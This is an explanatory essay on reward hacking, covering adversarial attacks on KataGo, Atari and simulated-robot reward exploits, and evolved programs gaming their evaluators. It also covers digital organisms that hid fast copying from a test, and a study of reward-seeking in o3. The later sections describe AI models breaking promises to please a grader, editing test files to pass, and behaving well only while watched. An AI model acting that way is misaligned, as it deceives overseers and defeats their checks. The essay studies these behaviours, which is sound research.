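The adversary won much as White does on the right-hand board above. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the area that KataGo had surrounded. KataGo then passed, although it was behind under Tromp-Taylor scoring, and the adversary passed too. The adversary's corner counted because it contained no enemy stones, but KataGo's territory did not count because the adversary's stray stones were still in it.

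KataGo's pass can look like a courtesy, because a person might pass in such a position, expecting both players to agree that the stray stones were dead. KataGo also has optional features that help it play under human conventions, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems nearly over.

Wang and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it, because KataGo had lost under rules that it had trained on and was set to follow. They had switched off the optional features, and most of their games used a command that did not support them. KataGo's training covered many sets of rules, all with automatic scoring, and its network received the current rules as an input. The set used in the tests was at least as common in training as any other.

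That version differs from plain Tromp-Taylor scoring only in that, before counting, it removes enemy stones from territory that would remain safe even if its owner passed for the rest of the game. This removal would not help Black on the small board, because if Black kept passing, White could fill column 2 and capture the whole black wall.

The scorer worked as intended throughout. It applied the same kind of count used in KataGo's training, and KataGo could have played on and captured the stray stones. The adversary could only place stones or pass, unlike some language models that have since played chess with access to the computer running the game. The adversary gained a great deal from predicting the behaviour of its opponent, not of an overseer.

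Someone who wanted a program to win by human standards could still reasonably call these victories hollow and blame the scoring rule, since people would have given KataGo the game. On that view, Tromp-Taylor scoring is a proxy, and the adversary found a policy that scores well through a gap in it. The small board shows that such a gap exists, but a second attack did not depend on it.

### The cyclic attack

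Wang and colleagues next prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. But the repair also stopped KataGo from passing in some positions where passing is the right choice because whoever moves first loses stones. In one example, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the repaired version had to move and lost by 25.5.

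The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program. Its moves led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Captured stones leave the board under every version of the rules, so nobody could dispute these wins by appealing to human conventions.

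The new adversary needed about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation, far more than the first. It also worked when KataGo searched ahead, winning 97.3 per cent of games against the original program running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers consider KataGo well beyond the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

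One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He beat a highly ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of their games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 when given a two-stone head start. The deciding game was a contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle. KataGo had improved since the earlier experiments, but the contrast still gives an idea of how much the cyclic attack helps.

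Self-play is a likely explanation. A network that plays only itself faces only the plans and mistakes it tends to produce. If neither side ever threatens a ring of stones properly, the network can misjudge rings without losing games for it. An exact score guarantees that each game has the right winner, but not that the training games cover everything a strong player should know.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

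From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, began from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped beating the updated networks, except when those networks used almost no search. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against a May 2023 network that used 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. One of these alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary and training KataGo against it. The resulting program beat all the earlier adversaries but often lost to new ones.

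| Defence | New attack | Games the attack won | KataGo's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, network of December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Training on cyclic positions, network of May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary trained separately | 81% | 512 |

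Most of these attacks were variations on the ring, but the gift attack was new. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from recapturing. KataGo made this mistake even though its network had an input that marked moves forbidden by the rule.

The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Cyclic attacks beat the transformer too, even though it might be expected to recognise a large ring more easily. Tseng and colleagues therefore regard self-play as a likely cause of the weakness. The choice of network may still have some effect, since *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining both designs resisted the cyclic adversary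 better than a purely convolutional one.

KataGo has continued to improve. Its training site lists more than 95 million training games and a very strong new network added in April 2026. Its creator has not declared the problem solved, and Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the remaining weaknesses of Go programs. The results up to 2024 suggest that it is fairly easy to teach a program to withstand known attacks but hard to teach it the general lesson, which human amateurs can learn from a short explanation.

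### Winning and playing well

AlphaGo Zero's reward ignored the margin of victory, which affected how the program played when it was ahead. Suppose one move wins 99 per cent of the time, by about a point, and another wins 98 per cent of the time, by about twenty. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the moves are worth 0.98 and 0.96, so the program should choose the first.

A Go teacher might call that move weak because it gives away 19 points, but it makes winning slightly more likely. When several moves all win almost every time, their values are nearly equal, so small errors in the estimates can decide which one the program plays. It may then give up points for no good reason. Go players noticed AlphaGo making such moves late in games it was winning. Similarly, in chess, AlphaZero received the same reward for a checkmate in three moves as for one in forty, provided the game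 finished before the length limit.

The slack moves cost nothing in a match, but they make the program a worse teacher.

The adversarial programs that beat KataGo are a more extreme case of winning without playing well. Trained with the ordinary reward for winning, they learned to beat one of the strongest Go programs in the world almost every time, yet they lose to human amateurs. Their makers wanted to beat KataGo, and the reward matched that goal exactly. If they had wanted strong Go players, a reward for beating a single fixed opponent would have been badly hackable in the formal sense.

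## Fixed scores in Atari games and robot simulators, and the exploits agents found

Many Atari games keep a running score rather than ending in a clear result like a win at Go. The games' designers chose the scoring to keep people playing, and researchers adopted it as the reward for their agents. Simulated robots had no existing score, so researchers who wanted them to walk wrote a formula for the reward. In both settings, agents found ways to score well that nobody had wanted.

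### How Atari points become reward

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets learning agents play dozens of games from the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. It runs the original game code in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At each step the agent sees the screen and picks one of up to 18 joystick actions, such as "up" or "left and fire". The reward is the change in the game's score, so shooting an alien worth 30 points earns a reward of 30. Scoring rules differ from game to game, and the original manuals usually explain them, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, a page of the software's official documentation.

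In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) see an advantage in using games made by an independent party, because this keeps experimenters' biases out of the tasks. But the people who chose the scoring rules did not have learning programs in mind. Machado and colleagues acknowledge that in some games an agent can get its best score by looping through small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal.

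The software keeps the agent away from some controls. The Atari 2600 has a reset switch, which a player could use to restart the game at a convenient moment. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explain that the software starts a new episode only on a separate command, and that most interfaces ignore the console's switch. When an episode ends, the emulator stops until that command arrives. The agent can therefore affect the score only by playing. But the game's own code keeps the score, so a bug in the game can also be a bug in the evaluator.

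### Clipping, time limits and randomness

Researchers often changed a game's points before training agents on them. DQN, a DeepMind program that reached human-level scores in many Atari games in 2015, replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1. This form of clipping allows the same training settings to work in games with very different point scales.

Clipping can also change which policy earns the most. Suppose an ordinary alien is worth 10 points and a mother ship 200, and an agent can hit five aliens in the time it takes to hit one mother ship. The mother ship earns more game points, 200 against 50, but after clipping, each hit counts as 1, so the aliens earn more reward, 5 against 1. Even if the designers wanted exactly what the game's points measure, the clipped reward would be an imperfect proxy for it.

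In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on unclipped scores and found that the agents concentrated on the most valuable targets, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. Their best Space Invaders agent hit every mother ship. In Alien, their agent picked up an item that makes the player invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and killed them for points, but it did not change its behavior when the invincibility ran out.

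An agent that never loses could play forever, so researchers limit the length of an episode, and that limit can also determine whether looping is the best policy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed 25,000 steps, which at four frames a step is 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes of play. Suppose one agent has found a loop that scores 10 points a second, while another finishes the game in four minutes with 12,000 points. Over 28 minutes, the looping agent scores more, with about 16,700 points. With a five-minute limit, it would score only 3,000. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) names maximum episode length as an issue that earlier testing standards had left open.

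Adding randomness makes it harder for an agent to score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. The original console had no source of random numbers, so the same joystick moves from the same start always produce the same game. To show that memorisation can work, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm that repeats the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change.

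They then introduced "sticky actions". At each time step there is a 25 per cent chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Farama Foundation documentation says the designers chose 25 per cent because it was the highest setting at which human testers noticed no delay. The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's barely changed:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
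|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute earned its points within the rules of each game, but its high scores didn't reflect the ability to respond to new situations, which the researchers wanted to measure. Sticky actions made scores a better measure of that ability without changing how the games award points. They probably also make it harder to trigger bugs that need exact timing. Machado and colleagues mention such bugs in Q\*bert as a reason not to rely on random starting positions alone.

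### What a simulated robot earns by standing still

One of the standard simulated robots is the Hopper, a one-legged figure that has to hop forward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the documentation for this environment, gives the reward for each step as

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (a² + b² + c²)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. Speed is in metres per second, and a, b and c are the twisting forces at the three joints, each between −1 and 1. The last term is a small penalty for effort. By default, the episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

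A Hopper that stands still has a forward speed of 0 and loses at most 0.003 points of reward per step for effort. Over a full episode it earns between 997 and 1,000, about a quarter of the 3,800 that the documentation lists as the threshold for the task. To reach the threshold, the robot would have to average about 2.8 metres per second without falling.

The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* describes a two-legged robot with six joints and the same reward formula. The bonus for staying upright is much larger for the Humanoid, which has arms, legs and 17 controlled joints. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* lists a reward of 5 per upright step plus 1.25 times the robot's forward speed, minus penalties for effort and for hard contact with other objects. Its joint forces cannot exceed 0.4 and the effort weight is 0.1, so the effort penalty is at most 0.1 × 17 × 0.4² = 0.272 per step.

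| Robot | Standing still for 1,000 steps | Moving at 1 m/s for 1,000 steps | Steps at 1 m/s needed to match standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 997 to 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Walker2D | 994 to 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Humanoid | 4,728 to 5,000 | 6,250 | 800 |

The last two columns exclude the penalty for effort, and the Humanoid's figures also exclude the penalty for contact. A Humanoid that walks at 1 metre per second and falls after 700 steps gets a reward of about 4,375, which is less than it would get for standing still. Early attempts at walking usually end in a fall, so training can easily settle on standing still.

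Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used a method that makes small random changes to a policy's weights and moves the policy in the directions that increase the reward. Because of the bonus for staying upright, the method found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps. They subtracted the bonus during training but kept it for testing, and their best Humanoid policies then averaged more than 11,500. They also criticised the common practice of reporting how many episodes an agent needs to reach a threshold score. One earlier team had set the Humanoid threshold at 2,500, which a robot standing still passes halfway through the episode.

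Removing the bonus for staying upright does not always help. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker, using a different learning algorithm. With no bonus, the agent had too much difficulty discovering a basic walk. A bonus of 1 worked best, and a bonus of 5 produced a robot that balanced but never stepped forward. The paper therefore treats the bonus as a way to guide the agent toward walking.

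The reward is flawed, since a Humanoid that stands still earns more than one that walks most of the way and falls. But this failure is milder than looping endlessly for points. Running earns more than standing still, so an agent trained with a better learning algorithm would run instead.

The code that computed these rewards also had ordinary bugs. Before version 5, all three environments gave the upright bonus even when the robot had fallen. This hardly mattered with the default settings, because a fall ended the episode. If a researcher turned that rule off, though, a robot would have kept receiving the bonus while lying on the ground. In version 4 of the Humanoid, the penalty for hard contact was always zero.

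### Five well-known exploits

Many of the best-known exploits come from evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning. Evolutionary search makes many variants of a program, scores each one on the whole task, and builds the next generation from those that scored best. The score, usually called fitness, serves as the reward. Unlike the rule for Pong, evolutionary search doesn't adjust individual moves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such experiments, including four of the five cases below.

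| Case | Training method | What failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners, 2016 | Reinforcement learning | The score rewarded the wrong thing | Several proposals |
| Q\*bert, 2018 | Evolutionary search | The game had a bug | None reported |
| Sims's swimming and jumping creatures, 1994 | Evolutionary search | The physics was approximate and had a bug | Patches to the simulator |
| Aircraft landing, 1997 | Evolutionary search | A number overflowed | None reported |
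| Five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe, 1997 | Evolutionary search | Opposing programs crashed | None reported |

**CoastRunners** is a boat-racing game, not an Atari game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent on it through Universe, the company's software for training and testing agents. Players normally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing well, and included the game in an internal set of tests for racing agents.

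The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

An agent could find this behaviour by trial and error, without understanding the scoring rule. If the boat wanders into the lagoon and hits a target, it gets points, so training makes the moves that led there more likely. If it then happens to turn back as the targets reappear, it gets more points, and training strengthens the turn as well. The targets keep reappearing, so the boat can go on earning points there instead of finishing the race.

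Judged by its score alone, the agent would have seemed an excellent racer, but anyone watching the boat could see the fault. As remedies, OpenAI proposed having the agent imitate human players, having people rate its episodes, or working out a common-sense reward from many similar games. Human ratings might well have stopped the circling, but fixing the score this way would also have introduced a human overseer.

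In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained a network with about 1.7 million weights to play it. In each round, 798 copies of the network, each with small random changes, played one game each. The algorithm ranked the copies by score and took a weighted average of the changes in the best 50, in which the top copy counted for about 8 per cent and the fiftieth for almost nothing. If a few copies found a bug that earned high scores, they would rank at the top and the next network would become more like them.

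The agent found two exploits. In the first, it waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent lost a life this way but earned enough points to gain another. Lehman and colleagues say that a known bug kept the game from counting the lost life. Either way, the agent could repeat the trick until time ran out. If Chrabaszcz and colleagues are right, the trick paid off because these agents trained on whole games. It would have been worthless in DQN's training, where each episode ended with the first lost life.

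The second exploit was a bug that had apparently gone unnoticed for decades. After finishing the first level, the agent jumped about, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the agent rapidly gained points without the game moving on to the second level. The score reached nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. The original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know about the bug.

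The exploit was unreliable. Only one of three training runs reached such scores, and the same trained network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their initial conditions. The average over all 30 was about 263,000, even though the agent usually failed to trigger the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed both exploits by watching the agent play. They could not explain why the second one worked, and they report no fix.

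In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, along with the simple neural networks that controlled their joints. When he selected for swimming speed, some creatures moved unrealistically fast by rapidly twitching small body parts.

The cause was Euler's method, which the simulator used to calculate motion. It treats movement during each short time step as a straight line. If a small part is turning in a circle, a straight step leaves it outside the circle. The error is about 0.004 per cent of the radius when the part turns half a degree per step, but about 13 per cent when it turns 30 degrees. Errors of this kind can add energy that no muscle supplied. Creatures that twitched faster got more of this extra energy, swam faster and left more offspring.

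When Sims selected for jumping, creatures evolved to exploit a fault in the collision code. If they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air. Sims patched this fault and one other, and later generations evolved ways of moving that obeyed the intended physics.

Sims's first attempts to evolve walking had failed because his score was a poor measure of walking, though the physics was right. He scored creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, stiff towers that fell over, sometimes somersaulting to travel further. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before he began to measure its speed.

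Evolved robots exploited approximate physics in later work too. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Selection produced robots with very few cells. The long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the force that pushed the cells out also moved the robots along. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

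In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier's deck. An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good program had to stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He became suspicious and, after finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, checked the physics simulator. Some programs were braking so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. A 16-bit number, for example, can go up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to zero. The simulator recorded no force and therefore no stress, so these programs got a perfect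 score for a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

Braking a little too hard would have made the score worse, so a search that began with gentle braking might never have found the overflow by small steps. But a varied first generation could easily include programs that applied enormous forces, and selection would copy them immediately. Lehman and colleagues do not describe the repair, but they report that the experience led Feldt to propose using evolutionary search to find software bugs.

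**Five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe.** Also in 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that used an exponential function to turn its output into board coordinates. With such a function, an output of 5 might mean a square about 148 places away, and an output of 20 a square about 485 million places away.

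Networks that opened with a very distant move won many games. Their opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Selection favoured distant moves because wins followed them, so the networks needed no representation of computer memory. Lehman and colleagues do not record who traced the wins to the crashes, or whether the class changed the rules.

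This is the only one of the five cases where the environment was clearly not closed. The network could only name a square, and the board was part of the game, but the opponents' memory was not. The boundary is less clear in Q\*bert, where the agent used ordinary joystick moves to put the game's scoring code into a state its programmers never intended.

### Gaps without a judge

Agents could exploit all of these evaluators, but they had no judge to mislead. CoastRunners, for example, counted targets correctly, and no one's opinion of the boat affected the score.

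The cases are weak evidence of how common exploits were. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" collection, so surprising cases are over-represented, and exploits that nobody noticed are missing. Still, they think a mismatch between the goal and the measure is probably the most common way for digital evolution to surprise researchers.

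The evidence here about reinforcement learning in particular consists of two cases, the CoastRunners boat and the robot that only balanced, which is less than the list of famous examples suggests. The flaws are in the scoring, but training methods differ in which flaws they find. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw clear differences between the solutions found by evolution strategies and by reinforcement learning in the same Atari games. The Q\*bert result, which came from evolution strategies, therefore shows that the game's score was exploitable, but not that a typical reinforcement learning agent would have exploited it.

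### The debugging loop

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes describes how researchers got useful agents despite the many gaps in the evaluators. In what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop", the programmers train an agent and see what it does. If it does something they didn't want, they turn it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. For CoastRunners, he suggests adding a reward for waypoints along the course, or removing the targets.

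Sims followed this loop when he patched his simulator, as did Mania and colleagues when they removed the upright bonus. One repair is not always enough. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the creatures that evolved were tall towers that did not move. He then scored creatures by how high they lifted whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some now appeared to jump almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw creatures with a heavy head on a long pole toppling over and swinging their feet into the air.

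In that case the scores looked like a breakthrough, and the problem became clear only when someone watched the creatures. Feldt was luckier because his results were too good to believe. A fault that changes the score only slightly can last much longer, as the upright bonus for fallen robots did.

Byrnes thinks the loop works well today and will keep working for some time, but he expects it to fail eventually. A sufficiently capable planner that wanted something its programmers didn't would anticipate that they might shut it down or change it, and would plan around that like any other obstacle. It might, for example, behave well for as long as anyone was watching.

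This is a prediction about future agents, and the cases above do not test it. The boat circled its lagoon in full view, and nothing suggests that it had any representation of the people who might change its reward. But the loop can also break down without planning. In another experiment Lehman and colleagues describe, digital organisms evolved to stop replicating in the environment where a researcher tested them, so his test missed the fast replicators he wanted to remove.

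## How a scoring exploit differs from training-gaming

The CoastRunners agent circled its lagoon because circling had earned points. A second agent could circle the same lagoon because it had worked out that a training program would change any policy with a low score. The two would look the same on video, and both would have found a scoring exploit, but only the second would be training-gaming.

A behaviour is a scoring exploit if it gets high reward through a gap between measured and intended success. Whether it is training-gaming depends on why the policy does it. Either can occur without the other. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, make this point in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) about models that are rewarded when their code passes automatic tests. One model might pick up the habit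 of marking every difficult test to be skipped, without ever reasoning about the reward. Another might reason about what earns reward and still write good code.

In Go, nobody could tell from an agent's play whether it was training-gaming. Suppose AlphaGo Zero had somehow learned that it was in training, and cared only about the +1 at the end of a game. It could get the +1 only by winning, so it would have played to win. So would a schemer that wanted the +1 to protect some other goal. When the evaluator is exact and the environment is closed, a training-gamer just plays well. AlphaGo Zero's good play is therefore no evidence about its motives, and the case that it wasn't training-gaming has to rest on something else.

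### Four tests

One way to distinguish a scoring exploit from training-gaming is to check whether the behaviour earns reward by changing the state of the game or by changing what the trainers find out and do about it. The football forward's dive works only if the referee believes it, whereas a goal counts because the ball is in the net. This check shows whether a model of the trainers would be useful in that setting, but not whether the policy has one.

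The representation test checks whether a policy network has an internal signal that represents being in training and uses it to choose actions. Researchers can search the network's activity for such a signal, then alter it and see whether the actions change.

In the cue test, researchers keep the task the same and change only the signs that someone is training or watching the policy. An employee who works hard only when the manager's car is outside would fail this test, because their effort depends on something unrelated to the work.

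In the transfer test, researchers move the reward to a new source and tell the policy about the change without letting it practise. A policy that acts from habit behaves as before, because nothing has weakened the habit yet, while a policy that aims at reward switches to the new source. The test has to come before any retraining, since enough practice with the new reward would change both kinds of policy.

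### Q\*bert and CoastRunners

| Test | Result for the two agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Points came from the state of the game | Known from how the games keep score |
| Representation | Probably no signal for being in training | Inference |
| Cue | No change in behaviour | Follows from what the agents could observe |
| Transfer | The old behaviour would probably continue | Inference, with one similar experiment |

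The boat earned points for hitting targets whatever OpenAI's researchers thought of its driving. The Q\*bert agent's habit of jumping off the pyramid did depend on the training procedure, since it would have been worthless if the trainers had ended each episode at the first lost life. But the procedure mattered only as a fixed condition of play, like the length of a football match. The jump didn't influence the procedure or hide anything from the trainers.

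Nobody seems to have searched either network for a representation of training, and finding one would be surprising. Both agents worked from the screen, and nothing on it distinguished a game that would change the weights from one that would not. Neither training method required the policy to make that distinction.

The result of the cue test can almost be deduced. A policy computes its action probabilities from its inputs, so identical inputs give identical probabilities, whether or not anybody is watching. The Q\*bert network's test games differed from one another only in their starting conditions, so its low scores in most of them don't show that it behaved differently under examination.

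OpenAI does not report testing the trained CoastRunners boat with the points moved. The nearest experiment, which Højmark and colleagues use as an example, involved another agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran right. Its policy did not follow the coin, let alone the reward itself. A similar result is therefore likely for the boat, though training can produce different policies in different games.

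### The organisms that played dead

A harder case comes from computer scientist Charles Ofria, whose digital organisms evolved to evade his test. The organisms were small programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for the computer's resources. Those that performed certain tasks on their inputs could run their code faster and so copy themselves more often.

Lehman and colleagues explain that Ofria wanted to study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations, without the complication of faster copying. He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent and left the rest in the population.

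Copying rates should then have stopped rising. They stayed flat at first but later began to climb. Ofria noticed that the test environment gave every mutant the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to reproduce and the system kept them.

Suppose a parent makes 10 copies an hour. One mutant performs an extra task and makes 15, so the system deletes it. A second mutant also makes 15, but a chance change in its code causes it to halt on the test's inputs. Its measured rate is 0, so it returns to the population, where it copies itself at 15 an hour. Its descendants soon outnumber the rest. The code has to respond to certain inputs, but it doesn't need to represent Ofria, the test or the threat of deletion.

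Ofria next drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution as in the ordinary environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. If an organism performs a task with probability p, it looks slow in the test with probability 1 − p. With p = 1 the system always catches it, and with p = 0 it gains no speed. With p = 0.5, half of these mutants pass and then copy themselves faster than their parents. The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so once an organism passed, its exact copies were not tested.

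The fix that finally worked was to track copying rates along each line of descent and, while the population was running, delete any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The organisms no longer had a separate test to pass, because their copying rates were measured in the same environment where the fast copying happened.

On two of the four tests, the organisms look like training-gamers. Halting helped the organisms only by changing what the inspection found, and they changed their behaviour when signs of inspection appeared. The representation test suggests they are not training-gamers, as far as anyone knows, because a response to particular inputs is enough to explain the halting. The history of the repair also suggests they are not. When Ofria randomised the inputs, an organism that understood the purpose of the test could have looked for another way to seem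 slow. These organisms could not, and the new trick had to evolve through further mutation and selection. Selection had produced concealment without any model of an experimenter, so a change in behaviour under inspection is not enough to establish training-gaming.

Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, traces the episode to research that appeared in 2001 and counts it as a real "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Muehlhauser's definition requires a system, or part of one, to learn to detect monitoring, hide its undesired properties while monitored, and show them afterwards. In the discussion thread *linkpost treacherous turns in the wild*, one commenter objects that the organisms had no plan and no model of people. Another replies that such toy results are the warnings one should expect from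 simple systems.

The commenters agree about what happened but disagree about what the term should cover. The organisms qualify under a definition based only on behaviour, provided that evolution across generations counts as learning, but not under the definition of training-gaming used here. The example is still a warning to anyone who relies on inspections, because Ofria's test failed just as it would have against a deliberate cheat. A more general explanation in the thread is that suppressing only the cases a test detects adds selection pressure towards cases it misses.

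AlphaGo Zero was also evaluated during training, in matches that decided which network would generate the next training games. Nothing in a network's inputs showed that a position came from one of these matches. More importantly, a network had nothing to gain by playing differently in them, because the goal was to win in both the matches and ordinary training.

Ofria's test removed organisms that copied themselves quickly, but fast copiers had the advantage in the population outside, so an organism did best by copying slowly in the test and quickly outside it. The fixed inputs gave it a reliable way to tell the two places apart. The random performers could conceal their speed without relying on those inputs, but the inputs made concealment much more efficient.

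### Moving the reward in a language model

Unlike the organisms and the Atari agents, language models have learned from text about how people train AI. Højmark and colleagues study reward-seeking in these models and give the details in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (whatever scores its output) and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is somewhat broader than training-gaming, since a grader may also be a monitor that watches the model after training. It includes both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else.

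One could tell a model what its grader wants. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. However, capable models may disbelieve such a note or treat it as a test, and then respond to what they think the testers want. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't reliable either. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

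The researchers instead changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and internal memos, that presented an invented fact as true. One example concerned preferences between two ways to build a list in Python, a short expression called a comprehension and a longer loop. The choice between them is mostly a matter of style. One copy of a model trained on documents saying that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so that the models could not simply imitate an example.

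Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂

where rate₁ is how often the first copy used comprehensions, and rate₂ is how often the second did. If the rates were 70 and 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

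The experiment also has to give the model a belief about an opposing party's preference. In early experiments, models given a belief about only one party's preference tended to assume that other parties shared it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using them. With only one belief, a model that wrote comprehensions to please its grader would look the same as one that wrote them because it thought users would like them too.

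The researchers mainly studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 retrained models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, and two directions. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Pairings without the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

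Another task tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish the work without that tool. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. When it read that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it did so 9 per cent of the time. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

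Two other models came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had trained them on coding problems until they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the originals:

| Model and behaviour | Comparison | Grader gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| o3, broken promises | Early checkpoint, then late | 16, then 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, comprehensions | Original, then after learning to cheat | 33, then 86 |
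| Kimi K2.5, comprehensions | Original, then after learning to cheat | 2, then 15 |

These are versions of the transfer test. The tasks stay the same, the model gets no practice with the new reward, and only its information about the source of reward changes. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the two cheating models had learned something more general than that trick.

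To check the method, the researchers trained three more models, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated whom each model had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training, which is plausible but makes the check less convincing.

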